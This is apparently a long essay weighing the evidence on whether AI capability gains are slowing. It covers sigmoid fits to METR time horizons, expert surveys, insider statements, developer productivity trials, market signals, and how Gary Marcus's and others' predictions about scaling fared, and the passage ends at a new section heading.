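The latest figures look exponential up to 27 hours, but they are compatible with a ceiling of 243 hours, nine times as high, and a midpoint about 11 months away. They are also compatible with a ceiling thousands of times higher. Sceptics are right that the smooth record does not rule out a slowdown starting next year, but it is not evidence for one either. Anyone who is nearly certain of a ceiling at a particular height must be relying on something other than the curve.

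### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the best-developed statistical case for a plateau. METR's original study had considered a sigmoid and found that its inflection point lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

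They also proposed a model with two parts, based on the idea that pretraining gains had levelled off just as reasoning took over. In it, a model's horizon is

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

where b is the capability of the base model and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning training. Each depends on the release date. Ge and colleagues tried three shapes for b and r: sigmoids, exponentials and flexible curves called splines. With sigmoids, base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then levelled off.

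The table gives the mean squared error of each fit and its square root, which shows roughly how far the fit typically misses. Ge and colleagues do not state the units, but they must be minutes, because METR's curve could not typically miss by 18 hours when the models' horizons were at most a few hours.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
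| Two-part model, sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, splines | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The comparison unfairly favours the single sigmoid, which has by far the lowest error in the table, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the sigmoid by minimising the same error that the table reports. METR fitted its exponential by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and the two-part models were fitted to predict success and failure on individual tasks. The bottom row shows how much this matters. With γ₂ set to zero, the two-part exponential model becomes a simple exponential like METR's, so it should be able to fit at least as well. Its error is more than eight times as large because it was fitted to individual task results instead of the horizon.

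All these errors are also measured on the data used for the fitting, and the sigmoid has three adjustable parameters, compared with the exponential's two. Ge and colleagues write that "Our goal is not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own", and they call continued exponential improvement plausible. They aimed to show that existing forecasts of exponential growth are fragile.

### Hours, logarithms and the ceiling that models passed

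Fitting raw times gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was 137. A curve that misses GPT-5 by 20% is off by 27 minutes, which counts as much in the fit as predicting 31 minutes for GPT-4, nearly eight times its actual horizon. The sigmoid's shape therefore depends mostly on a few models from late 2024 and 2025. Over such a short period many curves look nearly straight, and a sigmoid is straightest in the middle, so the fit tends to place the inflection point among the latest results.

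When a curve is fitted to the logarithms of the horizons, a 20% miss counts the same for every model. That suits these data better, because the uncertainty in a horizon grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. But logarithms also give a doubling from two seconds to four in 2019 as much weight as a doubling from two hours to four, so old models can hide a recent change in the trend. A forecaster worried about this can fit the logarithms for recent models only, and doing so for the past two years gives faster growth.

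The single sigmoid has already failed as a forecast. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, and the fitted midpoint fell between the releases of OpenAI's o3 (a time horizon of 92 minutes) and xAI's Grok 4 (110 minutes), so the ceiling must have been around 3 hours 20 minutes. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. For Opus 4.6, even the bottom of the 95% interval is more than 1.5 times the ceiling. The 27 hours in METR's November update is eight times the ceiling, though on partly different tasks.

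The two-part model allowed for more growth, and its ceiling is harder to work out. If horizons had doubled every seven months after GPT-5, they would have reached about six hours by June 2026. The model put reasoning halfway through its growth at that point, which suggests a ceiling of perhaps 12 hours, or somewhat more if base models were still improving. Public models seem to have passed that ceiling too.

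Neither failure shows that AI has no ceiling. Anyone can refit a sigmoid to the new data and get a later midpoint. But a method that would have put the limit at about three hours in late 2025 deserves little trust when it gives a new limit a year later.

The more lasting contribution of Ge and colleagues is an account of how a series of plateaus can look like steady growth. They consider a product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced midpoints,

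f(x) = σ(x − a) × σ(x − 2a) × … × σ(x − ka)

where σ is the standard sigmoid with a ceiling of 1, and the spacing a is at least 2. Before the first midpoint, f grows roughly like e^(kx). Each time x passes a midpoint, one factor flattens and drops out of the growth rate, which falls to about k − 1, then k − 2, and so on. After the last midpoint f levels off. Someone watching from inside the process would see years of rapid growth before it ended.

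Growth in this simplified product can only slow on a logarithmic scale, because growth in each of its factors does. The doubling time of METR's horizons has fallen from seven months to 3.6, so neither the simplified product nor a single sigmoid can describe the whole record. The two-part formula can, because its reasoning term starts near zero and then adds new growth. A speed-up therefore requires a new source of gains. Ge and colleagues conclude that progress will plateau unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives, and that judging whether to expect one requires knowledge of the field. Fitting more curves to the same 15 points cannot answer that question, because it is about causes.

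### Curves that fit equally well and forecast different futures

Jonas Moss reached a similar conclusion in a February 2026 LessWrong post, which Nguyen and Fithian list among the statistical critiques of METR's graph. Moss reanalysed METR's data with Bayesian methods and found that four curve shapes fitted it equally well but gave different forecasts. Moss also claims in the post's title that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude, which is a reason not to rely on figures like GPT-5's 25 minutes.

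If two curves fit the data equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so a forecaster who prefers one must be relying on something else, such as a base rate or a causal model.

The curves below illustrate how quickly such forecasts diverge. They are not Moss's, and all start from 27 hours in November 2026.

| Assumed path | Horizon in November 2027 | Horizon in November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
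| Doubling every 3.6 months | 272 hours | 2,740 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 89 hours | 291 hours |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 243 hours | 136 hours | 225 hours |

After one year the sigmoid is still ahead of the slower exponential, although it is the only one of the three approaching a limit. After two years it has fallen behind, and the fastest path is 12 times as high. Someone looking only at the 2027 figures could easily mistake the sigmoid for healthy growth and the slower exponential for the start of a stall.

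### Whether the vertical axis means anything

Critics also object that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but nobody knows how much ability a given difference in score represents. A small rise in score might reflect a large gain in ability, or a large rise might reflect a small gain. If so, a claim that capability is growing "exponentially" or "slowing down" may depend on the choice of scale.

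METR uses human working time because it has a meaning outside the test. But its usefulness depends on how closely it tracks difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian checked this with item-response theory, a method for estimating the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that took people longer were generally harder for AI. But tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes were all roughly equally hard for AI.

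A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Leading models were passing through the easier range in the GPT-4 era, so some of the growth then was probably less impressive than it looked on METR's graph. This does not explain the more recent speed-up, because horizons are now far above 30 minutes, where the relationship is close to a straight line again. Nobody knows whether it stays straight for tasks much longer than a day. Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could become unusually flat or steep there, which would bend the trend in horizons even if the underlying rate of AI improvement stayed constant.

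They also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. The steady upward trend therefore appears with either measure, but it looks exponential in hours and roughly linear in estimated ability.

The objection weakens claims about the speed of progress more than it weakens evidence against a complete stop. Changing the scale can change how steep a rising line looks, but it cannot make a flat line rise. If new models keep solving tasks that every earlier model failed, capability on those tasks is still increasing, whatever the units.

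In some fields, the time a task takes a human is a poor predictor of whether AI can do it. When METR tried the method on video-understanding tasks, it found little correlation between human time and AI success and questioned whether the measure was sound there. Nguyen and Fithian cite later research by Mertens and colleagues that found the same weakness across a broad range of labour-market tasks. A forecaster therefore cannot simply apply the doubling time from software to AI's effect on lawyers or nurses.

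### Whether the tasks resemble real work

The other main objection is that the tasks leave out features of ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people share the graph to suggest, often outright, that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The tasks are a narrow basis for that claim because each has clear instructions and a scoring program, whereas an ordinary project at work may have unclear goals and a client who changes their mind.

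METR concedes much of this. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour, and AI agents in its original study did worse on the messier tasks. It later found that the agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR defends the trend in horizons more than their absolute length. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to do the same.

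Naam compares the benchmark with work inside AI companies. In November 2026 he used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the time horizon METR's test would show for the leading models of 1 September, and got 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). With the same models in both settings, the ratios were similar, at 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam blames the gap between benchmark and internal results partly on how benchmarks select tasks. A test that needs a program to mark the answers will favour clearly defined tasks.

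Naam's comparison is good evidence that METR's horizon is not the length of project an AI can take over. Its implications for further progress depend on how the gap between the benchmark and real work changes. If the horizon on real work were always 100 times shorter, it would double just as often as the benchmark's, with a delay of two years at 3.6 months per doubling or nearly four years at seven months. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which means progress is slower on real work than on the benchmark, but the data cover only June to October 2026.

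METR has begun to include messier tasks. In one, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in the same article, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, and that they usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. The realism objection therefore supports the claim that AI is much less useful than its horizon suggests, and perhaps that it is improving more slowly outside software, but gives little support to the claim that improvement has ended.

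### What a real slowdown would look like

Suppose METR measures the best model available now and the best one available later, and finds that their time horizons are equal. Suppose also that each estimate has error bars as wide as those for Opus 4.6, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The table shows how many times more probable this result is if progress stops now than if it continues at each of two speeds.

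| Time without a measured gain | Compared with doubling every 3.6 months | Compared with doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 25 | 2.3 |
| 2 years | over 1,000 | 30 |

A flat year would be strong evidence that the recent pace had ended but weak evidence that progress had ended, because a return to the old pace could also produce a flat year by chance. Someone who initially thought a full stop was 20% likely would raise that to 86% if the only alternative were the recent pace, but only to 37% if the only alternative were the old one.

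More precise tests would help a great deal. Halving the error bars would raise the one-year ratio against the old pace from 2.3 to 30. Results from several developers would also help if they were reasonably independent.

The flat result would also have to come from a test with many tasks still unsolved. When models can already do nearly everything on a test, their scores stop rising even if the models are still improving, and the horizon is no longer a useful measure. Conversely, if developers train heavily on tasks like those in the test, scores can rise while other abilities don't improve. A slowdown that appeared at the same time on METR's longest tasks, on WeirdML and in companies' records of their own work would be much harder to attribute to flaws in a single test.

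A longer doubling time is not enough to identify a ceiling. If it rose from 3.6 months to seven and stayed there, growth would have returned to its long-run average. Near a ceiling, the percentage gains keep shrinking. A sigmoid that doubled every 3.6 months early on grows by 33% in the first 3.6 months after its midpoint, then by 20% and 11% in the next two periods of the same length. Three or four such drops in a row, on tests with room for higher scores, would be good evidence that one of the current sources of progress was running out.

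## Surveys, insiders, failures and money as evidence

Most people who feel sure about the future of scaling rely on indirect signs rather than on fitting curves. These signs include a disappointing model, a poll of researchers, a remark by someone who has worked at a leading company, an absurd mistake in a screenshot and a fall in share prices. The strength of each sign as evidence depends on how much more probable it would be if progress were ending than if it were continuing. The probabilities below are illustrative.

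### Good releases count too

The disappointing release in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 3, because it was 90% likely if progress had stopped and 30% likely if it had not. By the same figures, a good release is 10% likely if progress has stopped and 70% likely if it has not. Its likelihood ratio is 1/7, so one good release nearly cancels two disappointing ones.

Suppose the leading developers release ten models in a year and the results are independent. If eight disappoint, the combined ratio is 3^8 × (1/7)^2, or about 134, which raises someone's confidence that progress has stopped from 20% to 97%. If only three disappoint, the ratio is 3^3 × (1/7)^7, or about 1 in 30,000, and the same person should almost entirely abandon that belief.

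Someone who hears only about the failures cannot do this calculation. If each of ten releases has an independent 30% chance of disappointing even while progress continues, the chance that at least one disappoints is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. News that some leading company had a bad release this year therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.03, which makes it very weak evidence that progress has stopped.

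The strength of the evidence also depends on the claim. GPT-4.5 was some evidence that more pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains, but much weaker evidence that no method would improve AI capabilities further.

### What the AAAI survey asked

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society. The survey received 475 responses, 67% of them from people working mainly in academia and 19% from people in corporate research. Most (76%) thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The report's panel of 24 researchers also said that current systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot keep learning after training, and have no structured memory of past events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

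These are reasons to doubt that current methods will reach AGI, but a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect models to improve every year until 2040. Many respondents seem to have expected progress from a mixture of methods. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning they use explicit rules and logic.

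Suppose the chance of a survey finding a large majority of doubters was 90% if AI progress was about to end, and 65% if progress would continue for years but AGI needed new ideas. The ratio is about 1.4, so someone who thought there was a 20% chance that progress was about to end would raise that to 26% after seeing the survey.

Respondents also chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025) reports that 36% answered its questions. If the AGI questions had similar response rates, the 76% figure is based on about 150 to 260 people who chose to answer them.

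### The 23% that was not a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, together with superforecasters, who are people with very accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The institute asks the panel for numerical forecasts and repeats some questions over time. An early survey described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. The institute initially reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

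The question actually asked each panellist to predict what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the world best matched each scenario. If all the panellists were certain that 23% of them would choose "rapid" and that "moderate" would win, the average answer would be 23%, even though nobody gave "rapid" any chance of winning. The average would also be about 23% if they all saw a two-thirds chance that "rapid" would narrowly win a three-way split with 34% of the votes, and a one-third chance that it would get none.

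A critic who writes as titotal explained the error, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected it. The institute's revised *Introducing LEAP* reports that experts predict 23% of panellists will say the world best matches the rapid scenario.

Another objection was that the panel had no option for progress slower than "slow", so anyone expecting a full stop had to treat "slow" as the nearest match. Experts expected 28% of the panel to choose it, and nobody can tell how much of that share, if any, expected progress to stop. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a panel nearly certain of a full stop.

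Small changes in the wording of a survey question can greatly change the forecasts. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. For AI that could fully automate every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by how people respond to the two questions.

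### What the panel expected in 2026

The institute surveyed its panel again in April and May 2026, this time defining AGI in detail. A commercial system had to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore nearer 40% than the 50% that a median date of 2050 would suggest on its own.

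Another question bears more directly on whether progress will stop. When the survey opened, the best AI model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours on METR's software tasks. The median expert thought it as likely as not that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Both were expecting more than a fivefold rise. (A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey had closed.)

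Panellists had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards rank at 7 and the rise of humans at 10. Over nine months, among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Suppose experts had a 95% chance of giving answers like these if progress was going to continue, and a 60% chance if it was about to end, since people often miss an approaching end. The ratio of 0.63 would lower someone's probability that progress is about to end from 20% to 14%. These answers don't contradict the AAAI survey, because a person can expect the software tasks AI can complete to get five times longer by 2030 and still think that scaling alone will never produce AGI.

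### When a hundred opinions count as three

A poll of 100 experts is worth much less than 100 independent judgments if they read the same papers and one another's forecasts. Let r be the average correlation between their errors. The number of independent opinions that would be equally informative is

n/(1 + (n − 1) × r)

With n = 100 and r = 0.3, the experts are worth about 3.3 independent opinions, and adding thousands more with the same correlation barely changes that. Suppose ten experts think progress is ending, and each opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the opinions are independent, together they multiply the odds that progress is ending by 1.5^10, or about 58. With a correlation of 0.3, they are worth about 2.7 independent opinions and multiply the odds by roughly 3.

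AI forecasters' predictions move together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a group of forecasters and finds that only Benjamin Todd brought his date for AGI forward during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed a forecast brought it forward. Much of this must be a shared response to the same new models. Some of it is copying, since the author, who is one of the forecasters, treats other people's changes as evidence. Counting the author's forecast alongside theirs therefore counts part of the evidence twice.

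Forecasts can also share data. The AI Futures Model originally used METR's time horizons to predict when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that improvements to the model and its evidence shortened its forecasts slightly. One of the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists justified a "moderate" forecast for 2030 by extending METR's trend. An optimist who cites METR's graph, the original model and that panellist is therefore relying mostly on the same data.

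Doubt spreads in the same way. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in the field, reject language models as a route to AGI. Fifty people persuaded by them add little evidence beyond what the two already provide. Someone who reached the same conclusion from different evidence adds more.

### Insiders' knowledge and insiders' interests

People inside AI companies know how unreleased models perform, so their testimony is valuable. But they may also gain from making certain claims, true or not. That motive makes them more likely to make a claim when it is false, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

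In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. The head of a company that needs to raise money has good reason to sound optimistic. If he had a 95% chance of saying this when progress was going to continue and an 85% chance when it was going to end, his statement should lower a 20% credence that progress will end only to about 18%. A statement from Altman that progress had stalled would be much stronger evidence, because he would have a strong incentive not to make it.

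Sutskever's remark in 2024 that the gains from pretraining had levelled off deserves more weight than Altman's optimism. Sutskever had helped build OpenAI's models and had long argued for scaling, so he was revising a view that had served him well. But he also had an interest in making the remark, because his new company could hardly outspend Google and stands to gain if ideas matter more than size. Suppose there was a 60% chance that he would make the remark if it was true and, with nothing at stake, a 15% chance if it was false. He would then be four times as likely to make it if it was true. If his interest raises the second figure to 30%, he would be only twice as likely.

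That ratio applies to the claim that more pretraining no longer helps much. His testimony counts against the claim that AI capability will stop advancing, since he was building a company to advance AI by other means.

Developers' decisions can be more informative than their remarks because mistakes cost money. OpenAI's 18 months of work on a single pretrained model was consistent with what Sutskever had told Reuters. Developers later returned to larger pretraining runs, which showed that they expected bigger models to be worth the cost. By then they also had better RL methods to use on those models, so Sutskever may have been right when he spoke.

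### Absurd errors and missing achievements

Suppose a chatbot answers a billion questions a day and gives an absurd answer to one in ten million, or 100 a day. If the next version halves the error rate, it will still give 50 absurd answers a day, enough for users to keep sharing screenshots. Finding an absurd answer is almost equally likely whether or not models are improving, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

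Error rates are more useful to a forecaster. If each new generation of models makes the same kind of mistake as often as the last, while developers are trying to fix it, that is evidence of a limit on that kind of task. It may be weak evidence about other tasks, since a system that fails at something people find easy may still be reliable at something they find hard.

For an achievement that has not happened, the calculation is short. Let q be the chance that it would have happened by now if progress were continuing, and assume that it could not have happened if progress had stopped. The likelihood ratio of its absence is then

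1/(1 − q)

If q is 10%, the ratio is 1.1 and the absence means almost nothing. If q is 50%, the ratio is 2, and if q is 90%, it is 10. For a single missing achievement to raise someone's confidence from 20% to 99%, q would have to be about 99.75%. Few people would have given any particular achievement such a high chance in advance, and it is easy to exaggerate afterwards how firmly one expected it. The estimate of q should also allow for other reasons for the absence, such as cost, regulation or nobody having tried. The argument that AI has produced no new ideas is of this kind, and it also depends on that claim being true.

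### The programmers whom AI slowed down

People who think AI is stalling often cite a study of experienced programmers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for METR. The developers had an average of five years' experience on the software projects they worked on, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours on average, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. When the developers could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

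Developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Nobody had expected this, and the developers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time. The table compares their beliefs with the measurements, including those from a follow-up that METR began in August 2025.

| | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | |
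| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured, late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured, late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The first trial is good evidence that AI was less useful to these programmers than they believed. It is hardly evidence that progress was ending, because one measurement can't show a trend. AI was about as likely to slow these programmers down in early 2025 whether much better tools were a year away or none were coming. Becker and colleagues warned that future models might speed up developers in this same setting.

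The follow-up points to improvement. For the ten developers who returned, the two confidence intervals overlap only between 2% and 9% slower, so the effect of AI is unlikely to have stayed the same. But METR (2026) considers the new figures unreliable. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their time hard to record.

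The missing people and tasks are mostly those for which developers expected the most from AI. METR therefore thinks the raw figures probably understate the benefit, and says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that newer models speed developers up materially. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a blogger writing as TFD estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. The largest estimated speed-up for any one developer was 25%, but the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

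### What programmers say about themselves

Because trials have become so difficult, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, asking in several ways how AI had changed the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value they would have produced without it, while the median for speed was 3 times. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes some low-value work quick enough to be worth doing. A researcher might now spend minutes building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, without the project gaining much from it.

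These multiples are not reliable as literal measurements. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged AI in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look up the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part.

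The change in the estimates over time is a little more informative than their size. Asked about each date in the same words, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. If people always exaggerate by the same factor, the increase is real. But respondents gave all three figures at once, and someone who believes that AI is improving will tend to remember the past as worse than it was.

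Counting output can overstate productivity, because AI can increase the number of lines of code without getting more work done. Becker and colleagues timed tasks chosen in advance for this reason. The eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic may also overstate how much more work got done.

### Revenue, investment and share prices

Financial evidence has an advantage over surveys because people who misjudge a product or an investment lose money. But revenue measures demand, which can keep rising for years after models stop improving. If businesses doubled their use of the same models every year at the same prices, revenue would double every year. Revenue can also stay flat while models improve, for example if customers use three times as much AI but competition cuts the price by two-thirds.

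The growth in AI companies' revenue, which Todd put at 4.7-fold in 2025, is weaker evidence of continuing progress than it looks, because businesses still had plenty to do with existing models. A quarter without revenue growth would be equally weak evidence that progress had ended. What customers pay for the newest model when last year's costs much less would be better evidence. If they keep paying a large premium, they presumably notice that the new model is better.

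In METR's survey, the median participant said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. The question was hypothetical, and some people named more than their whole salary. But even accurate answers would only measure how much people value the tools they already have, which isn't evidence about AI's future.

Investment is better evidence of expectations, since executives see results before the public does. Epoch AI estimates that spending on training has recently grown 3.5-fold a year. If the largest companies had privately seen their gains disappear, some would probably have begun to cut back. But spending can lag behind the evidence because data centres take about two years to build, and the companies watch one another, so their budgets are not independent judgments. The companies can also use the same chips to serve customers if training stops being worthwhile.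 A fall in spending on training while spending on inference kept rising would be a clearer warning.

Forecasters also risk counting investment twice. If their model already treats investment as a cause of progress because it buys computing power, they should count it as a sign of executives' confidence only to the extent that this confidence reveals something beyond the effect of the money.

Share prices reflect investors' opinions about both capability and profit, so a fall in price alone doesn't show which opinion changed. Suppose investors think an AI company will be worth $2 trillion if capability keeps rising and $500 billion if it stops. Ignoring risk and interest, a market value of $1.4 trillion implies that they see a 60% chance of continued progress. If the value falls to $1.1 trillion, the implied chance could have dropped to 40%. It could also still be 60%, with investors expecting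 a new competitor to make the company worth 21% less whether or not capability keeps rising.

On the same assumptions, someone 99% sure that progress is over should value the company at $515 billion, less than half the lower price. That person could bet that the price will fall by selling borrowed shares and buying them back later. But the bet could lose money even if progress stops, because strong demand for existing models might keep the price up for years.

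## How earlier predictions about scaling turned out

Sceptics have been saying since at least 2022 that AI progress is stalling, and they have mostly been wrong. Optimists have been predicting human-level machines for much longer, and were mostly wrong about how soon improvements in AI would change things outside tests.

### What makes a prediction scorable

Scoring a prediction fairly requires knowing exactly what it claimed, by what date and with what probability, and what would have counted as failure. Few predictions about AI include all of this. One that comes close is a bet made at the end of 2024 between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of scaling, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If a panel of judges finds that AI systems could do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity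 that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

At those odds, the bet favours Brundage only if the chance of AI doing eight tasks is above 10/11, or about 91%, so his accepting it suggests he was very confident. It is much weaker evidence of Marcus's confidence, because the bet favours him at any lower chance.

Stating probabilities for a whole set of predictions works even better. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers five areas, including video and mathematics. In each, it gives AI about an 80% chance of doing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. If those figures are right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. If AI manages all ten, the forecasts were too pessimistic, even though every "80%" prediction came true.

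The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who said 60% and was wrong scores 0.36, and someone who said 99% and was wrong scores 0.98. Always saying 50% scores 0.25. Most people who announced that scaling would stop bringing progress gave no probability, so nobody can grade their forecasts this way.

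Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, asks people who believe in a limit to name in advance a specific line that language models will never cross, and to admit their mistake if models cross it. Carlini, a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, had set such a limit himself in about 2021. He thought that a model trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. Models soon could, and he wrote that he had been wrong.

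### Marcus and the wall of March 2022

The most famous claim that scaling was reaching its limits came from Gary Marcus in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He wrote, more cautiously than the title suggests, that the field "may already be running into scaling limits" and was perhaps near the point of diminishing returns, but he gave no date or probability. He also argued that predicting words was not the same as understanding them, and that trustworthy AI would need symbols and explicit rules as well as neural networks.

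His evidence was reasonable for its time. When GPT-3 was asked to continue a story about a thirsty person who had mixed a little grape juice into some cranberry juice, it wrote that the person drank it and died. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere had built larger models and found that scaling began to falter on measures such as truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In a contest at the dungeon game NetHack, a program built on hand-written rules had beaten the best neural networks by a score of three to one.

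OpenAI was demonstrating GPT-4 to Bill Gates five months later. Marcus calls it "one more huge advance" in Marcus, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, his fullest argument that events have vindicated him. He says he had been agnostic in 2022 about how many more leaps there would be, and concedes that he did not foresee how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research would work. He makes five points:

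- Adding data and computing power to existing language models did not produce AGI, and industry leaders now admit that scaling laws are only observed regularities.
- Newer systems combine neural networks with rules, as he had recommended.
- After GPT-4 there was no further leap across the board.
- Models still make things up and reason badly.
- Companies with similar models have ended up in a price war.

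Marcus's strongest point is about scaling. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, declared "The Game is Over!" because he thought all that remained was to make models bigger and more efficient. He was wrong, as much of the progress after GPT-4 came from RL training and from letting models reason for longer. Marcus can fairly say that he had called for new techniques.

The point about rules is weaker. His example is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose developers used rules to check some of its answers during training. But a neural network still does all the reasoning, so R1 is quite different from the hybrid he described in 2022.

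His forecasts of what would follow were less accurate. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) accepted that longer reasoning would help "at least for a while", but expected it to work mainly in mathematics and coding and probably not to rescue the industry. He told readers to expect a major correction, "possibly soon". The longest time horizon METR measured then rose from 92 minutes for o3 that spring to 27 hours in November 2026, though the tests were partly different. He was right that the clearest gains would come where a computer can check the answer, but an 18-fold rise seems much larger than the "mild improvements" he saw companies making.

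Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That was one of its arguments, and it is easier to defend than the title. More recently he has focused on money. Marcus (2026) predicted trouble in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published in November 2026, because training is expensive, competition is fierce and profits remain elusive. He acknowledged an argument that reliability is improving, but thought it might not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. He could be right about all of this even if capability keeps rising.

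Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of the word "wall". *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) uses it only for the case where more data makes a model worse, and finds no sign of this across several orders of magnitude. It argues that typical exponents of 0.05 to 0.10 make scaling too expensive to sustain. Halving the reducible error takes about 1,000 times the computing power with an exponent of 0.10, and about a million times with an exponent of 0.05. On this view, developers could always get a better model by spending more, but they would eventually be unable to afford it.

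### Orion, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

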